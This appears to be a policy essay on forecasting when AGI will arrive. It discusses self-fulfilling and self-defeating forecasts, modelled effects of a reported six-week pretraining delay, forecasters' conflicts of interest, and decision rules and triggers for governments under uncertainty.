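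> If AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030, as judged by a panel chosen in advance, American GDP will grow by about 3.5% a year in 2045–49, with an 80% chance of between 1% and 7%. The chance of AI progressing that fast is 14%. The growth forecast is 2.5% when slower progress is included. These figures are economists' judgements and rely heavily on past growth. Giving a 10% weight to a model in which AI does all work and growth reaches 18% would raise the average for the fast case from 3.5% to about 5%. It would be reasonable to raise the forecast if growth exceeds 4% for three years in a row before 2035, or to lower it if productivity has changed little five years after AI reaches this level.

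Anyone who thinks 3.5% is far too low can now argue for a specific change, such as giving the model with 18% growth a weight of 50%, and calculate what difference it makes.

Both versions are much longer than the originals, and most people will see only the part that fits in a headline, so forecasters should decide which part they want repeated. "A 25% chance by the end of 2030" is better than "2040", the median from the same forecast, because a date on its own looks like a prediction that AGI will arrive that year.

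## What happens when people act on these forecasts?

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If investors believe a forecast that AGI is close, they will pay for more chips and researchers, which may make it arrive sooner. A forecast that helps to bring about what it predicts is *self-fulfilling*. If a government believes the same forecast and restricts AI development, AGI may arrive later than predicted, which would make the forecast *self-defeating*.

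### Moore's law and AI investment

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year until 1975. It did, and Moore then revised the prediction to a doubling every two years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, "Moore's law" became a self-fulfilling prophecy that drove the industry. Companies feared falling behind competitors who kept pace with it. From 1992 the American chip industry wrote shared roadmaps that used Moore's law as their baseline. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan records that Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and that the international roadmap continued until 2016.

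Moore's law probably helped companies coordinate, but it didn't set the pace by itself. Its first ten years of success came long before the industry's roadmaps. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) also shows that chipmakers beat the 1975 version, which predicted a doubling every two years. Memory chips doubled in capacity about every 18 months, and people then changed the "law" to match.

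AI forecasts may work similarly. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. They also consider investment one of the more robust signals of where AI is going, because investors risk their own money. But if investors act on published timelines, a modeller who treats their spending as independent evidence for those timelines counts the same opinion twice.

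Such a forecast can fulfil itself only in part. A prediction that companies will spend ten times as much on training can come true because investors believe it. But the spending will produce AGI only if the underlying theory is also right, and investors' belief doesn't affect that.

People who forecast a catastrophe usually hope that others will act on the forecast and prevent it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers and governments can change the risk from AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If they respond to a warning and nothing goes wrong, the warning may look like a false alarm even if it was correct.

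### When a public forecast can still be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave a partial answer. Write $P$ for the published forecast and $R(P)$ for what actually happens once people have reacted to it. A correct public forecast is a number for which

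$$R(P) = P$$

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the main result, that such a number exists if $R$ is bounded and continuous. Continuous means that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome. For a probability, a graph of the true chance against the forecast shows why. The true chance can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0%, or above 100% when the forecast is 100%, so a curve without jumps must meet the line where the two are equal.

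Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 50% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads to precautions that lower the chance by 0.4 points. Then

$$P = 0.5 - 0.4P, \qquad P = \frac{0.5}{1.4} \approx 36\%$$

A forecaster who publishes 50% will be wrong, because the true chance will fall to 30%. One who publishes 36% will be right.

Forecasting correctly is difficult because the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If they react only half as strongly, the correct number is 42%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

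There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, while customers in a bank run are trackers. Suppose AI investors are trackers, and they all invest if the forecast chance of AGI by 2035 is at least 50%, but otherwise don't. If the actual chance is 70% when they invest and 20% when they don't, forecasts of 70% and 20% would both be correct, and the forecaster's choice between them would affect how likely AGI is.

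### A forecast that can't be right

Suppose a government will halt AI development if the published probability of AGI by 2035 reaches 30%. The true chance is 50% without a halt and 10% with one. Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't apply here because the government's reaction changes abruptly at 30%.

| Published probability | Government's response | True chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
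| 10% | Does nothing | 50% | 0.41 |
| 29% | Does nothing | 50% | 0.29 |
| 30% | Halts development | 10% | 0.13 |
| 50% | Halts development | 10% | 0.25 |

No published number is accurate. A forecast of 50% leads to a halt, which makes the forecast wrong. If the forecast is 10%, the government is reassured and doesn't order a halt, so the chance stays at 50%.

The last column shows that scoring forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score normally rewards people for stating their real belief, but here the best score comes from publishing 30% knowing the true chance will be 10%. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster whose forecast affects the event can gain points by making the outcome more predictable, as well as by being accurate.

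Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can stay calibrated by choosing their forecasts partly at random, even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. In the example, the forecaster tosses a coin for each of many identical countries and publishes either 29.9% or 30%. Half of the countries halt development and half don't, so AGI arrives in 30% of them on average, and the forecasts look calibrated. But each forecast is about 20 percentage points from that country's true chance. Perdomo acknowledges a similar weakness, showing that forecasts can pass strict tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For AGI, which will arrive at most once, the method would amount to letting a coin toss decide whether to halt development.

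A much better solution is to publish conditional forecasts, such as "50% if development continues and 10% if the government halts it". Both numbers stay accurate whatever the government does. Officials can also use such forecasts to see what difference a policy would make, so Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

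Conditional forecasts have to describe the condition precisely, since a halt in one country is very different from a worldwide one. They can also mislead if the condition is a sign of danger. Suppose governments halt AI only after a frightening accident. AGI might then be more likely in worlds with a halt than in worlds without one, even though the halt itself makes AGI less likely. The forecaster should therefore estimate what a halt would change if everything else stayed the same. Even then, only the forecast that matches what governments actually do, halt or not, can be tested.

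### What a six-week delay would change

In a recent case, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in pretraining its latest frontier model so that it could address security. Pretraining is the long first stage of training a model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

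*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The estimate depends mainly on research continuing during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments with help from existing models, so the training run that starts in January can use what they learn in the meantime. If research stopped too, the resulting delay would presumably be far longer. Going six weeks without the postponed model would slow research a little if that model were only slightly more useful than existing ones, but much more if it would have doubled the pace. Delaying one company also doesn't delay the first dangerous AI by much if another company is close behind.

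The model's predicted dates are very uncertain, but its estimate of the delay need not be as uncertain. If the modellers have set the threshold for automating research too low, for example, its dates with and without the delay will both be too early, and much of the error will cancel when they subtract one from the other. But errors about pretraining won't cancel. Lifland and colleagues only changed their model in August to reflect that software improvements need a training run before they take effect. If the model still underestimates how much depends on new training runs, the estimated delay of 2 to 3 days could be much too short.

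The same group's estimates for other measures give some idea of scale:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work |
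| Limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of computing power | About a year for an "intelligence explosion" |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The waits have a larger effect than the pretraining delay because they apply again to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. It uses the same group's model, so it isn't an independent check.

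None of these figures measures how much safer AI becomes. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, and six weeks of good work on those could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only three days. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which the estimate of the pretraining delay leaves out.

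### Forecasters with something to gain

Anthropic predicts powerful AI and sells it. A forecast that AGI is near can help such a company attract investors and staff, and a warning about danger can encourage rules that its smaller competitors struggle to afford. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a forecast, but it can also be good for business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its plans, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

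Forecasters outside the companies have interests too. Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, so it has a reason to find that a voluntary six-week delay achieves little. But the group published its model, so others can check the result.

Companies also control much of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research are private. They also report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

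### When a rough probability is enough

A government doesn't always need a precise forecast to make a good decision. Suppose preparing for early AGI costs $10 billion and still leaves a loss of $20 billion if AGI does come early. Waiting costs $100 billion if AGI comes early and nothing otherwise.

| | AGI comes early | AGI doesn't come early |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 30 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

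If $p$ is the probability of early AGI, preparing has the lower expected cost when

$$10 + 20p < 100p$$

which means when $p$ is above 12.5%. Forecasters who disagree about whether the probability is 20% or 60% can therefore stop arguing, because preparing is better across the whole range. If their range is 5% to 40%, the forecast doesn't settle the decision, and it may be worth paying for better evidence about whether the probability is above or below 12.5%.

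The answer depends just as much on the costs. If preparing would reduce the loss only from 100 to 80, the threshold would rise to 50%, and a range of 20% to 60% would no longer settle whether to prepare. Sarma and colleagues warn that the costs of preparing are easy to underestimate. Regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. They add that almost any precaution looks worthwhile if its supporters can point to a large enough catastrophe.

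People can also agree on the forecast and still disagree about what to do. Amodei and Lifland both expect very rapid progress and want to slow it down, but they disagree about how, and a better estimate of when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle that. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years and probably require an agreement with China.

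### Plans that work in more than one future

When the range of forecasts is too wide to show which strategy to choose, planners can use *robust decision making*, a method for situations of deep uncertainty. They test each strategy in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and then try to improve it. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of these futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

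Imagine that a smaller programme of outside testing and emergency planning costs 4 and leaves a loss of 40 if AGI comes early. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of early AGI | Wait | Smaller programme | Full preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 9 | 12.5 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 18 |

Between 5% and 40%, the smaller programme costs at most 2 more than the best option, while full preparation can cost 6 more and waiting can cost 22 more. A government that can't narrow the range therefore has a good reason to choose the smaller programme.

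Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments make this kind of investment, including in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. They also recommend *scenario planning*, in which officials work out how they would respond to several detailed futures. Plans for hard cases often help in easier ones, but to decide how much to spend on each scenario, planners still need at least a rough idea of which ones are likely.

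Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They prefer to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, fixing insecure software protects hospitals from human hackers as well as from AI. Such measures are easy to justify because they don't depend on a forecast. But they help much less against a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, and many take years to put in place, so they are more reassuring if AI changes society slowly.

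### Triggers that may fire too late

Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first may be close, since GPT-6 Astra can already finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to the report Faisal relayed. One doubling of that task length would bring it to two weeks.

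Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to take effect as soon as a dangerous ability exists, even if nobody is selling it. Help for workers can wait until there are measurable effects on jobs, but governments need to build the systems to deliver it before then. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

They don't want any trigger to cause an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance and tend to argue about its importance once AI has crossed it. A trigger that only starts a discussion avoids committing a government to a bad rule, but it also delays action.

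That time could determine whether a law takes effect soon enough. Suppose a government starts work on a law when AI can complete one-month tasks, and wants it in force before AI can complete one-year tasks. The time horizon would have to double about 3.6 times in between, which would take 25 months if it doubles every seven months but only 14 if it doubles every four. A law that takes 18 months to pass and put into effect would be ready in the first case and too late in the second. At the faster pace, the government would have to start when AI could complete tasks of about 88 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

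Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, the most important decisions may come before the evidence is clear, and many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. They conclude that governments should start now and prioritize measures they can carry out quickly. Governments could also do most of the slow work in advance by passing laws that give officials specific powers once a set condition is met.

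Earlier triggers will cause more false alarms. In the original example, preparing unnecessarily wastes 10, while failing to prepare for early AGI adds 70 in losses, so up to seven false alarms would be worth accepting for each real one. This assumes that the government still takes alarms seriously after several false ones.
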